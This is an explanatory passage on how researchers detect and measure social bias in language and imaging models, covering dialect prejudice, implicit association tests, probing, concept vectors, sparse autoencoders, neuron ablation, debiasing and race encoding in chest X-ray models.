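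Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with African American English. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' adjectives for the dialect agreed best with the ones Americans chose for African Americans in 1933, and were even less favourable on average. When the prompts named African Americans instead, most of the models produced adjectives more favourable than those in any of the human studies.

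*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans and with speakers of the dialect. For GPT-4, the top five for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", and the top five for speakers of the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

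Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against dialects or unusual spelling could not adequately explain the results, after testing the models on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on texts containing random errors. Such a bias was a possible explanation because words like "lazy" and "ignorant" are also common insults for poor people of any race. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" (about to), were enough to bring out the stereotypes.

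The study also tested the models on hypothetical decisions. When the models matched speakers to jobs, they linked the dialect least with jobs that need a university degree, such as professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

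The conviction percentages don't show how a model would behave with a full case file. No court would convict someone over a tweet about bad dreams, and a model that convicts 62% of the people who write in standard English would be useless as a judge. The comparison between dialects is still good evidence of prejudice under the working definition. The models treated people worse because of their dialect, which acted as a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that can stand in for race.

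Larger models showed more of this covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. GPT-3.5, whose training, unlike that of its predecessor GPT-3, included people's ratings of its answers, had much more favourable overt stereotypes than GPT-3. The covert stereotypes hardly changed, averaging −1.0 for GPT-3.5 and −1.1 for GPT-3 on a scale from −2 to 2. Hofmann and colleagues note that common datasets for this kind of training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

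### Models that pass the explicit tests

An *explicit* test uses a direct question about a stereotype, or one that can be answered only by relying on a stereotype. In one test of this kind, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, asked 12 models whether various scenarios were biased. On average, DeepSeek-R1 failed to recognise bias in 3% of them, GPT-4o in 12% and a small Llama model in 33%. The models missed bias more often when the scenario included a question that was not insulting, such as one about which of two people was giving the other a chance to learn how to use a phone.

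An *implicit* test looks for the association without asking about it. Bai and colleagues gave models a list of words and told them to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one run, GPT-4 had to choose "boy" or "girl" for 14 school subjects, half of them sciences. It assigned seven subjects to each, and five of the girl's were humanities while five of the boy's were sciences. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts one:

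5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. When GPT-4 had to choose between "black" and "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found a significant bias for 19 of them. Some of this bias may reflect associations with colours more than with people, since "black" and "dark" have negative meanings unrelated to race. The bias was weaker but still present when the researchers used African or Arab names.

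The study also tested the models' decisions. In a typical prompt, the model was asked to write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then choose which of them should lead a management workshop and which a wedding workshop. Most of the models tended to give Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and those with white-sounding names for higher-status ones. The models refused about a fifth of such requests.

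A forced choice can make a small tendency look large. A model that gives Ben a 51% probability and Julia 49% will choose Ben every time if it always outputs the likelier name. The bias was smaller when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. GPT-4 approved of science for female students 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. But employers often have to choose between two candidates for one job, and then a small preference can decide who gets it.

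To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7. The score predicted decisions better than word embeddings did, but the researchers tested the link on only one model. The first answer may also have influenced the second. After writing "Julia" next to "wedding" seven times, a model may continue the pattern even if it would have decided differently without the list.

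### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-list test with and without these steps. They used 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, and ran each test 50 times.

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
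|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences between the models may explain part of the fall. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they prompted it to think step by step.

If reasoning weakened learned associations in general, it should also affect associations that have nothing to do with people. Apsel and Jones tested this with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear with positive or negative words, such as "restore", which often comes before "peace", and "cause", which often comes before "damage". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly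 change this tendency in any of the four model families.

The most likely explanation, which Apsel and Jones offer cautiously, is that companies train their models to avoid social stereotypes, and reasoning gives that training more influence over the answer. Companies don't train models to avoid bias about the word "cause". Differences in training could explain why GPT and Claude improved but Gemini and Llama did not. The explanation also fits the results by topic, since the score fell most for the link between race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, and hardly at all for skin tone, where words like "dark" have many harmless uses.

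Apsel and Jones did not measure decisions, so the finding does not show that reasoning models treat people more fairly. They point out that a model may score better on this task and still show bias in other ways.

### Associations and decisions in medicine

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both associations and decisions in ten models, using medical examples. In one task, a model wrote profiles of a white patient and a Black patient, then chose which was more likely to follow medical advice. ChatGPT-4o chose the white patient. It cited distrust expressed by the Black patient, a detail the researchers had not supplied. Across all tasks and models, 66.4% of valid decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

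The results for DeepSeek's reasoning model were less encouraging than those for GPT and Claude. Its average association score was 0.32, compared with 0.47 for the standard model, but Jia and colleagues did not count this as a significant reduction. Some of the reasoning included justifications for the biased choice, such as the claim that a group of patients had been less compliant in the past.

Jia and colleagues report odds ratios that contradict their conclusion that associations predict discriminatory decisions. In their main analysis, of DeepSeek's standard model, the odds ratio for gender was 0.055, so each extra point on the association score divided the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 18. The ratios they report for race and healthcare were also far below 1. The researchers suggest that strong stereotypes trigger the models' safety training while weaker ones do not. A mistake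 in how the data were coded could produce the same pattern.

Topics with more stereotyped associations did not always have more stereotyped decisions. The average association score was 0.56 for social class and 0.18 for religion, yet only about 56% of decisions followed the stereotype for class, compared with 70% for religion. On health insurance, ChatGPT-4o's associations were as stereotyped as the test allows, but its decisions went against the stereotype slightly more often than with it. A hospital that chose a model by its association scores would therefore have focused on bias against uninsured patients and missed bias against patients who asked for a religious diet.

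## How can a prejudiced category be found inside a model?

Finding that a model treats two groups differently does not explain why. A hiring program might mark women down because of their names, their hobbies or gaps in their careers, and each cause would need a different fix. Some methods of finding the cause only require running the model on carefully chosen inputs, while others require access to the numbers inside it.

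### Changing only the group

In a counterfactual input test, the auditor changes only the part of an input that signals someone's social group, then compares the outputs. Suppose a hiring program gives an application from Thomas 72 points out of 100 and the same application from Fatima 64. The name must have caused the eight-point gap, because nothing else differs. A single pair might reflect something odd about those two names, so researchers use many. The benchmark CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, according to *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026). In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other replaces the group mentioned with a different one. Hofmann and colleagues used tweets in two dialects for the same purpose.

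The test gives direct evidence that a cue affects the output, but it does not show how. It can also miss proxies. The promotion model, which learned that good employees stay late, has no record of anyone's sex, so changing "female" to "male" in the personnel file would not change its output. An auditor could vary the number of late evenings instead, but only if she already suspected they mattered.

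A swap can also change too much or too little. The names Thomas and Fatima suggest different religions and ethnic origins as well as different sexes, so any of these could account for the eight points. If the application mentions captaining a women's football team, changing only the name to Thomas produces a text unlike anything in the training data.

### Probes and control tasks

An auditor can run the model on data about many people whose group she knows and record the representation of each person at some layer. She then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the group from these representations. If the probe does better than chance on people it has not seen, the representations encode the group.

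A high score can mislead, because a powerful probe may do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They studied probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for instance. These tags follow no rule of English, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

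selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The choice of measure also affects which layer researchers identify as encoding a property. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

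A similar check could be used on a probe for race in photographs. The auditor could give each person a random label and apply it to all of that person's photographs. If a probe trained on these labels can predict them for new photographs of the same people, it is recognising individuals, as the classifier trained on BFW may have done.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike the ideal solution to the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property.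 A safer reading is that high selectivity only rules out the possibility that the probe scored well by memorising.

To find a prejudiced category inside a model, an auditor has to show that the model connects a group with a label such as "doctor" or "good employee". Even a perfectly accurate probe for gender shows only that the model encodes gender, and there may be a good reason for that, as when a medical model encodes a patient's sex.

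### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured such connections in image classifiers, including how much the output "zebra" depends on the concept of stripes. The user collects pictures that contain the concept and others chosen at random, records the network's representation of each at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

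For any picture of a zebra, the method then calculates how fast the "zebra" score would rise if its representation, h, moved a little way in that direction. This is the directional derivative:

S = ∇score(h) · v

Here ∇score(h) lists, for each number in h, how much the score rises per unit increase in that number.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, applies the method to whether the concept "woman" matters to the prediction "doctor". Suppose a layer's representation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network turns them into a "doctor" score of 3h₁ − h₂². The score's slopes with respect to h₁ and h₂ are then 3 and −2h₂. Suppose the direction towards "woman" is v = (0.6, 0.8).

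For a picture with h = (1, 2), the slopes are 3 and −4, so S = 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.4. Making the representation slightly more like that of a woman would therefore lower the "doctor" score. Moving a distance of 0.1 along v, to (1.06, 2.08), lowers the score from −1 to about −1.15, close to the predicted drop of 0.14. For another picture, with h = (1, 0.5), the slopes are 3 and −1 and S is +1.0, so the same change would raise this doctor's score.

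Because the sign of S can vary from picture to picture, Kim and colleagues report the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. If it were positive for only 20 of 100 pictures of doctors, the category "doctor" would lean away from women. In a network's final step, each score is a weighted sum, so the slopes are the weights and S is the same for every picture.

Unlike a counterfactual input test, this method doesn't require a realistic picture of the same doctor as a woman. But a small step along v may lead to a representation that no real photograph would produce. The result also depends on the example pictures. If the women in them are mostly outdoors and the random pictures are mostly indoors, v will point partly towards "outdoors", and a low score for "doctor" may only mean that doctors work indoors.

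### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers choose a concept before they use a probe or concept vector. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the representation into many features, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. They study these features rather than the model's own neurons, the individual numbers that its layers compute, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

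A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a representation h into a much longer list u, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Training makes most entries of u zero for any one input. In a common version, it minimises

|h − h′|² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …)

where h′ is the rebuilt representation and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. With only a few entries available for each input, a good solution is often to give each recurring feature an entry of its own. These entries are usually called features or neurons, but "units" avoids confusion with the neurons of the original model.

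*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) used the method to study what a model learns from its training text. Mahran and Simbeck trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, from Fanny Burney to George Eliot, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of its eight layers. They gave the model 665 short prompts, which they had labelled with 11 concepts such as "female", "male", "marriage" and "wealth". They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it was active more often on prompts with the concept than on prompts without it.

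The number of selective units rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, and deeper units tended to mix several concepts. The links between concepts resembled the world of the novels. In the last layer, marriage was strongly linked to society and wealth but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck also report that the model encoded "male" as a fairly separate concept, while "female" was linked to nearly everything else. They tentatively suggest that the novels' female point of view may explain this.

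Mahran and Simbeck's figures only partly support the contrast. Six of the seven best detectors they list were for "male". Across all layers, though, about 8% of units had no second concept, both among those that mainly detected "male" (6 of 74) and among those that mainly detected "female" (10 of 121). "Female" also has more units, and so more chances to form links. Some links come from the labels themselves, since the prompt "His wife" is labelled as female, male and marriage. The researchers did not switch off any units, so the study doesn't show whether the links affect what the model writes.

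### Switching the units off

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's representations of faces without race, age or gender labels. They then used such labels to find "social neurons", units that were active for at least 90% of one group's pictures but less than 90% of any other group's. For each group, they set the most active of these units to zero, rebuilt the representation, and blended it with the original.

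CLIP searched a set of faces for matches to descriptions such as occupations and adjectives, and bias was measured as how far the results departed from an even mix of groups. For adjectives, treating the image encoder reduced gender skew from 21.9 to 14.2, and treating the text encoder reduced it to 7.1. In InternVL2, a model that answers questions about pictures, the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women fell by 40–50%.

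They also compared the social neurons with randomly chosen units in the image encoder, this time using the rebuilt representation alone, without any blending.

| Units switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Racial skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

Switching off the age and race units reduced age and race skew respectively. But switching off the gender units reduced gender skew no more than switching off random units did, and less than switching off the age units did. With the blend that An and colleagues used for their main results, gender skew was 13.9 for the gender units and 14.1 for random ones. Most of the fall in gender skew therefore seems to come from rebuilding the representation, which loses information of all kinds. Without blending, CLIP's accuracy on an easy test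 of everyday objects dropped from 99.5% to 59.1%. The method would have seemed to locate gender bias in a handful of units if it had not been compared with switching off random ones. An and colleagues do report that switching off gender units in the text encoder reduced only gender bias.

### Following a stereotype through the layers

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, applied several of these methods to the same three language models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each with 8 or 9 billion weights. They asked the models questions about six social categories in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the text makes clear that the grandson is struggling. The model must say who was not comfortable with the phone.

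The researchers tested whether a linear probe at each layer could distinguish a question followed by the correct answer from the same question followed by the stereotyped answer. The probe scored highest in the middle layers, between 0.85 and 0.90 out of 1, while control probes stayed at about 0.5, the level of chance. The researchers also estimated each layer's influence on the output, using slopes much like those for concept vectors. The last layer had the most influence, and it came after the probe's peak by 36% to 53% of the model's depth.

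It is less certain that the probe detected a stereotype. In these questions the stereotyped answer is also the wrong one, so the probe might detect that an answer contradicts the text. In the questions about age, it might detect only that the answer names an old person. Neither would require a stereotype, and assigning random labels to words would not rule out either possibility.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues looked for units in sparse autoencoders that were more active for the stereotyped answer. In Llama, 139 of these units already had descriptions, and 123 of the descriptions matched the social category used to find the unit, with themes such as body weight or kinship. When the researchers switched units off one at a time, some removals reduced bias on another benchmark and others increased it. For disability, bias rose on average with one set of autoencoders and fell with another.

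Two of the four sets were for the same Llama model. Removing a unit changed the bias score by −0.055 on average with one set and by +0.0002 with the other. The sets differ in several ways, including their training text and how many units are active at once. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so which "bias features" an auditor finds depends partly on the autoencoder she uses.

### A few neurons or many?

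Two studies from 2026 looked for stereotypes in models' neurons and reached apparently opposite conclusions. In January, Voria and colleagues reported that BERT stores each stereotype in a few neurons. They turned sentences from CrowS-Pairs into 1,018 short statements, such as the claim that young people lack a work ethic. For each statement, GPT-4o mini wrote ten sentences with the group's name left blank, such as "… are often accused of lacking work ethic", and BERT had to fill in the blank.

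One study used integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible for each stereotype. This method raises a neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the missing name. On average, between one and three neurons per stereotype passed the study's threshold, and different stereotypes rarely shared neurons.

Voria and colleagues then silenced the neurons they had found for each type of stereotype, 13 to 18 on average, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the right word. In the four basic versions of BERT, perplexity rose by about 70% to 130% on sentences about that type of stereotype. It also rose on sentences about other types, by 30% to 40% in three versions and by about 100% in the fourth, although the researchers describe the effect as selective.

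*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, April 2026) studied GPT-2 and a small Llama model with StereoSet, a benchmark that varies the trait instead of the group, as in "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and the same sentence with "clean". The GPT-2 neurons that responded most strongly to stereotyped words were spread over all 12 layers. Switching off the top 100 of each kind, one at a time, changed the likelihood of the stereotyped word by an average of 0.03% or less, and between 41% and 51% of the removals made the word more likely.

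In D'Souza's other experiment, a probe distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance, so the information it used was fairly concentrated. But switching off the most important neurons in the models themselves hardly changed how often they preferred the stereotyped sentence. The share fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2, a difference of about five sentences in more than 4,000, and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama.

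D'Souza's explanation is that each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it, so a stereotype can reach the output by many routes. A probe on GPT-2's word representations, before any layer had processed them, was 73% accurate. The best probe on the later layers was equally accurate, so both probes may have relied mainly on which words occur, such as "dirty" or "clean".

Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped word a probability of 8% and the opposite word 6%, and silencing some neurons halves both, to 4% and 3%. The perplexity of a single word is one divided by its probability, so the stereotyped word's perplexity doubles from 12.5 to 25, and Voria and colleagues would report a large effect. D'Souza would report none, because the ratio between the two probabilities is still four to three.

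The studies also use different models and differ in whether the missing word is the group or the trait, and in whether each stereotype has its own set of neurons. A fair comparison would apply both measures to both sets of neurons in one model. Until someone does that, the January study shows that a few neurons help BERT complete stereotyped sentences, but it doesn't show that silencing them makes BERT favour the stereotype less. It also isn't clear that every completion expresses a prejudice, since people do often accuse the young of lacking a work ethic. D'Souza's result rules out only the neurons that the two searches picked.

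### Associations that nobody listed

Both studies, like most tests of this kind, started from published lists of stereotypes. An auditor using such a list will not find a prejudice its compilers never thought of. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, tried to avoid this by letting models write freely. The researchers asked for short stories about one or two people at a given location, such as a school, and varied the people's gender, race or religion. With 87 locations, each version of the two-person prompt produced over 29,000 stories.

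Another language model then extracted each character's main traits from the stories, and a program merged traits with similar meanings. A trait Y counts as distinctive of group A if it passes a standard test of statistical significance and has a score above zero:

score = (stories about A with Y − the lowest such number for any other group) / all stories about A

Finally, a language model removed traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women. Hundreds of associations remained for most groups. In stories by a small Llama model, women were more often nervous in legal and policy settings. When the prompt asked for difficulties and conflict, Asian characters more often struggled to communicate. Pan and colleagues also found associations that few lists of stereotypes would contain, such as Black characters being successful entrepreneurs.

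The score filters traits poorly when there are more than two groups. Suppose each of four races appears in 100 stories, and the trait "ambitious" turns up in 30, 29, 28 and 10 of them. The scores are 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0, and the first three are statistically significant, so "ambitious" counts as distinctive of three of the four races. Something like this may have happened with "nostalgic", which is among the strongest associations for both white and Asian characters in arts and leisure settings. Some traits will also pass the significance test by chance when a program checks thousands of them.

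The model that extracts the traits may add stereotypes of its own, for example by describing the same behaviour as "nervous" in Emily and "careful" in John. Pan and colleagues checked 50 stories by hand and judged 93% of the extracted traits correct, but an overall figure would not show whether errors differ by group. They could have tested for this by swapping the names in finished stories and extracting the traits again.

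This study mainly examines outputs, but in one variant the researchers copied the model's internal representation of a character from an early layer into a new prompt that named nobody, then had the model write a story. They found more associations for gender this way (332 for women, up from 277) but far fewer for religion (369 for Buddhists, down from 755). The method still needs someone to choose the groups, so these stories would not reveal a prejudice against people from a particular region or with a particular illness.

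### Passing the test after a repair

If researchers repair a model by reducing the number that a test measures, the model will pass that test even if other bias remains. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this with word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. An influential method had defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he". The repair set this position to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, so "nurse" ended up no closer to "she" than to "he".

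To see why this may not be enough, suppose each word has only two numbers, and the first is its position between "she" and "he". "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.7). The repair sets the first number to zero for all three words. "Nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and "captain" is still far from both, because the second number also separates the words by gender.

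Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias before the repair. They had a program sort the repaired words into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the repair. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time after the repair and 98.3% before. With a different method, which confines gender to a single number during training and then discards it, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time. In the word-embedding association test, male names were still associated with careers and female names with family.

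Some of what remained may be ordinary meaning. The most biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "teammates" and "rookie" on the other, and any embedding that preserves meaning will keep words about sport apart from words about babies. The 92.5% therefore does not measure stereotypes alone. Ordinary meaning is a weaker explanation for "nurse", because its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", jobs that share a stereotype at least as much as a subject.

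An employer's software could use either kind of grouping. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from past decisions to prefer men's résumés. With the repaired embedding, it could still learn to mark down one cluster of words, including words that never appeared in its training examples. A repair therefore needs to be checked with a measure it did not adjust, and preferably with the decisions the software makes about people.

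## Does encoding a group mean using it?

A neural network can identify from a chest X-ray whether a patient is Black or white, which radiologists can barely do. If a network trained to detect disease also learns to encode race, it might apply different standards to Black and white patients. It might instead encode race without using it, and a probe gives the same result in both cases.

### When the output ignores the group

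As before, a representation *encodes* a group if a probe can read the group from it better than chance. A model *uses* the group if changing the information about it inside the model changes the output. The two can come apart even in a network whose final step is a weighted sum, with weights w. Let v be the direction, one unit long, in which the representation separates the groups. Moving a patient's representation h a distance t along v changes the score by

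score(h + tv) − score(h) = t(w · v)

If w and v are at right angles, w · v is zero and the move changes nothing.

Suppose a network sums up each X-ray in two numbers. The first, h₁, measures the shadow that fluid casts at the bottom of the lungs, from 0 to 1. The second, h₂, is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The network reports fluid when this score is above zero:

score = 2h₁ − 1

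A probe that checks the sign of h₂ correctly identifies every patient's group. But the weights w are (2, 0) and the direction v between the groups is (0, 1), so w · v is zero. The network outputs "fluid" whenever the shadow exceeds 0.5, regardless of the patient's group.

Now turn the weights by 14 degrees, to (2, 0.5):

score = 2h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 1

| Shadow (h₁) | Score in group A | Score in group B |
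|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The network now reports fluid in group A when the shadow exceeds 0.25, but in group B only when it exceeds 0.75. Two patients with a shadow of 0.6 therefore get different diagnoses if they belong to different groups. The probe still identifies every patient's group correctly, because the representation hasn't changed and the probe applies its own learned weights to it, not the network's.

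Real representations separate the shadow from the group less cleanly. If patients in group B tend to come to hospital later, with more fluid, then h₁ also carries information about the group. Group B's average score will be higher even in the first network, which responds only to the shadow.

### Reading race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, which for Black patients is the chance that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. On chest X-rays from the same source as the training images, the AUC for Black patients was 0.98 or 0.99. On X-rays from other hospitals, it was still at least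 0.95. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

The researchers looked for a simple explanation and found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build 0.65. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

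These networks were trained to predict race, so the results mainly show that X-rays contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues went further and wrote that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different races. They inferred this from earlier reports of unequal performance without testing it, and acknowledged that they had established no new disparities.

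Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why encoding a group is weak evidence that a model uses it. They took a network trained to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, froze its layers, and trained a new final layer to predict race. They repeated this with three other networks.

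| What the network first learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs encoded race just as well as the one trained to find disease. The first network was never trained to diagnose, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but may give any number of false positives.

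The researchers also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, and examined the directions in which its representations varied most. Disease varied mainly along one direction and race along others, which is close to the case where the two are at right angles. Yet at a fixed threshold, the original network found fluid around the lungs in 71% of the Black patients who had it, compared with 77% of the white patients. When the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figures were 72% and 78%.

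False alarms were also rarer for Black patients, at 18% against 21% after resampling. A tilt like the one above would produce both fewer detections and fewer false alarms, but the same pattern would appear if the fluid in these patients tended to be milder and their lungs otherwise clearer. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak link.

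### Stronger encoding, larger gaps

If networks use the group information they encode, those that encode more of it should treat groups less equally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* with thousands of networks, including 3,456 trained on X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each disease, they compared how often a network missed it in different groups. For the label "no finding", they compared how often the network classified ill patients as healthy.

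Networks that encoded a group more strongly had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding", 0.71 for race with fluid, and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lung. One repair method trains a second network to predict the group from the first network's representation, while training the first to make that prediction fail. This could close the gap between old and young patients in detecting enlarged hearts with little loss of accuracy. On images from other hospitals, the networks that encoded the least about groups tended to remain the fairest.

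Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical models use demographic shortcuts. Their evidence makes that likely, especially for age, but the correlation they found across networks could have another cause. Training settings that make a network learn more about age may also make it learn other peculiarities of one hospital's images. A method that concentrates training on the worst-served group also closed the gap for enlarged hearts, although it doesn't try to remove any information.

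In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their reports without separate diagnostic labels. On 666 test images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, but the difference between groups in missed disease was much larger for the model. In a second test, on 480 X-rays, a probe on CheXzero's representations reached an AUC of 0.92 for identifying female patients and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists identified sex fairly well, but they did much worse on age and scarcely better than guessing on race.

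This evidence doesn't establish that the model is less fair because it can detect race and the radiologists can't. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The comparison of missed disease also rests on few Black patients. About 5% of CheXpert's images come from Black patients, so if the test images are typical, only about 36 of the 666 do, and fewer still show any one disease.

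Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The researchers built training sets in which most of the ill people were of one sex and most of the healthy people of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test set. Accuracy generally fell for the combinations that had been rare in training, so the networks had learned to treat sex as a sign of disease. The effect was weaker for race, possibly because the dataset had too few Black participants to allow such a lopsided training set. The experiment shows that networks will use group membership when doing so helps them fit the training data, but it does not show whether they do so on ordinary hospital data.

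### Erasing the group

Researchers can test for use by removing the group information and seeing what changes. The simplest way, as in the repair of word embeddings, is to set the representation's position along the group direction to zero:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

In the two-number example, this turns both (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1) into (0.6, 0), so even the tilted network gives both patients a score of 0.2.

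As with word embeddings, removing one direction is seldom enough to stop linear probes from detecting a group. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, removes the direction it found, and repeats with a new probe until no probe does better than chance. LEACE, a later method, achieves the same result in one step, using a formula for the smallest change to the representations that keeps any linear probe from beating chance.

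Both methods protect only against linear probes. Suppose h₂ is 1 for half of group A, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. The two groups have the same average, so the best a linear probe can do is give everyone the same probability of belonging to A. But a rule that ignores the minus sign identifies the group perfectly. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found a similar pattern in RETFound, a model for photographs of the retina. Before erasure, a small neural network predicted whether patients were 60 or older with an AUC of 0.722. After LEACE, linear probes were at chance, but the small network still scored 0.721. A network like this that makes predictions from the erased representations could therefore still use age.

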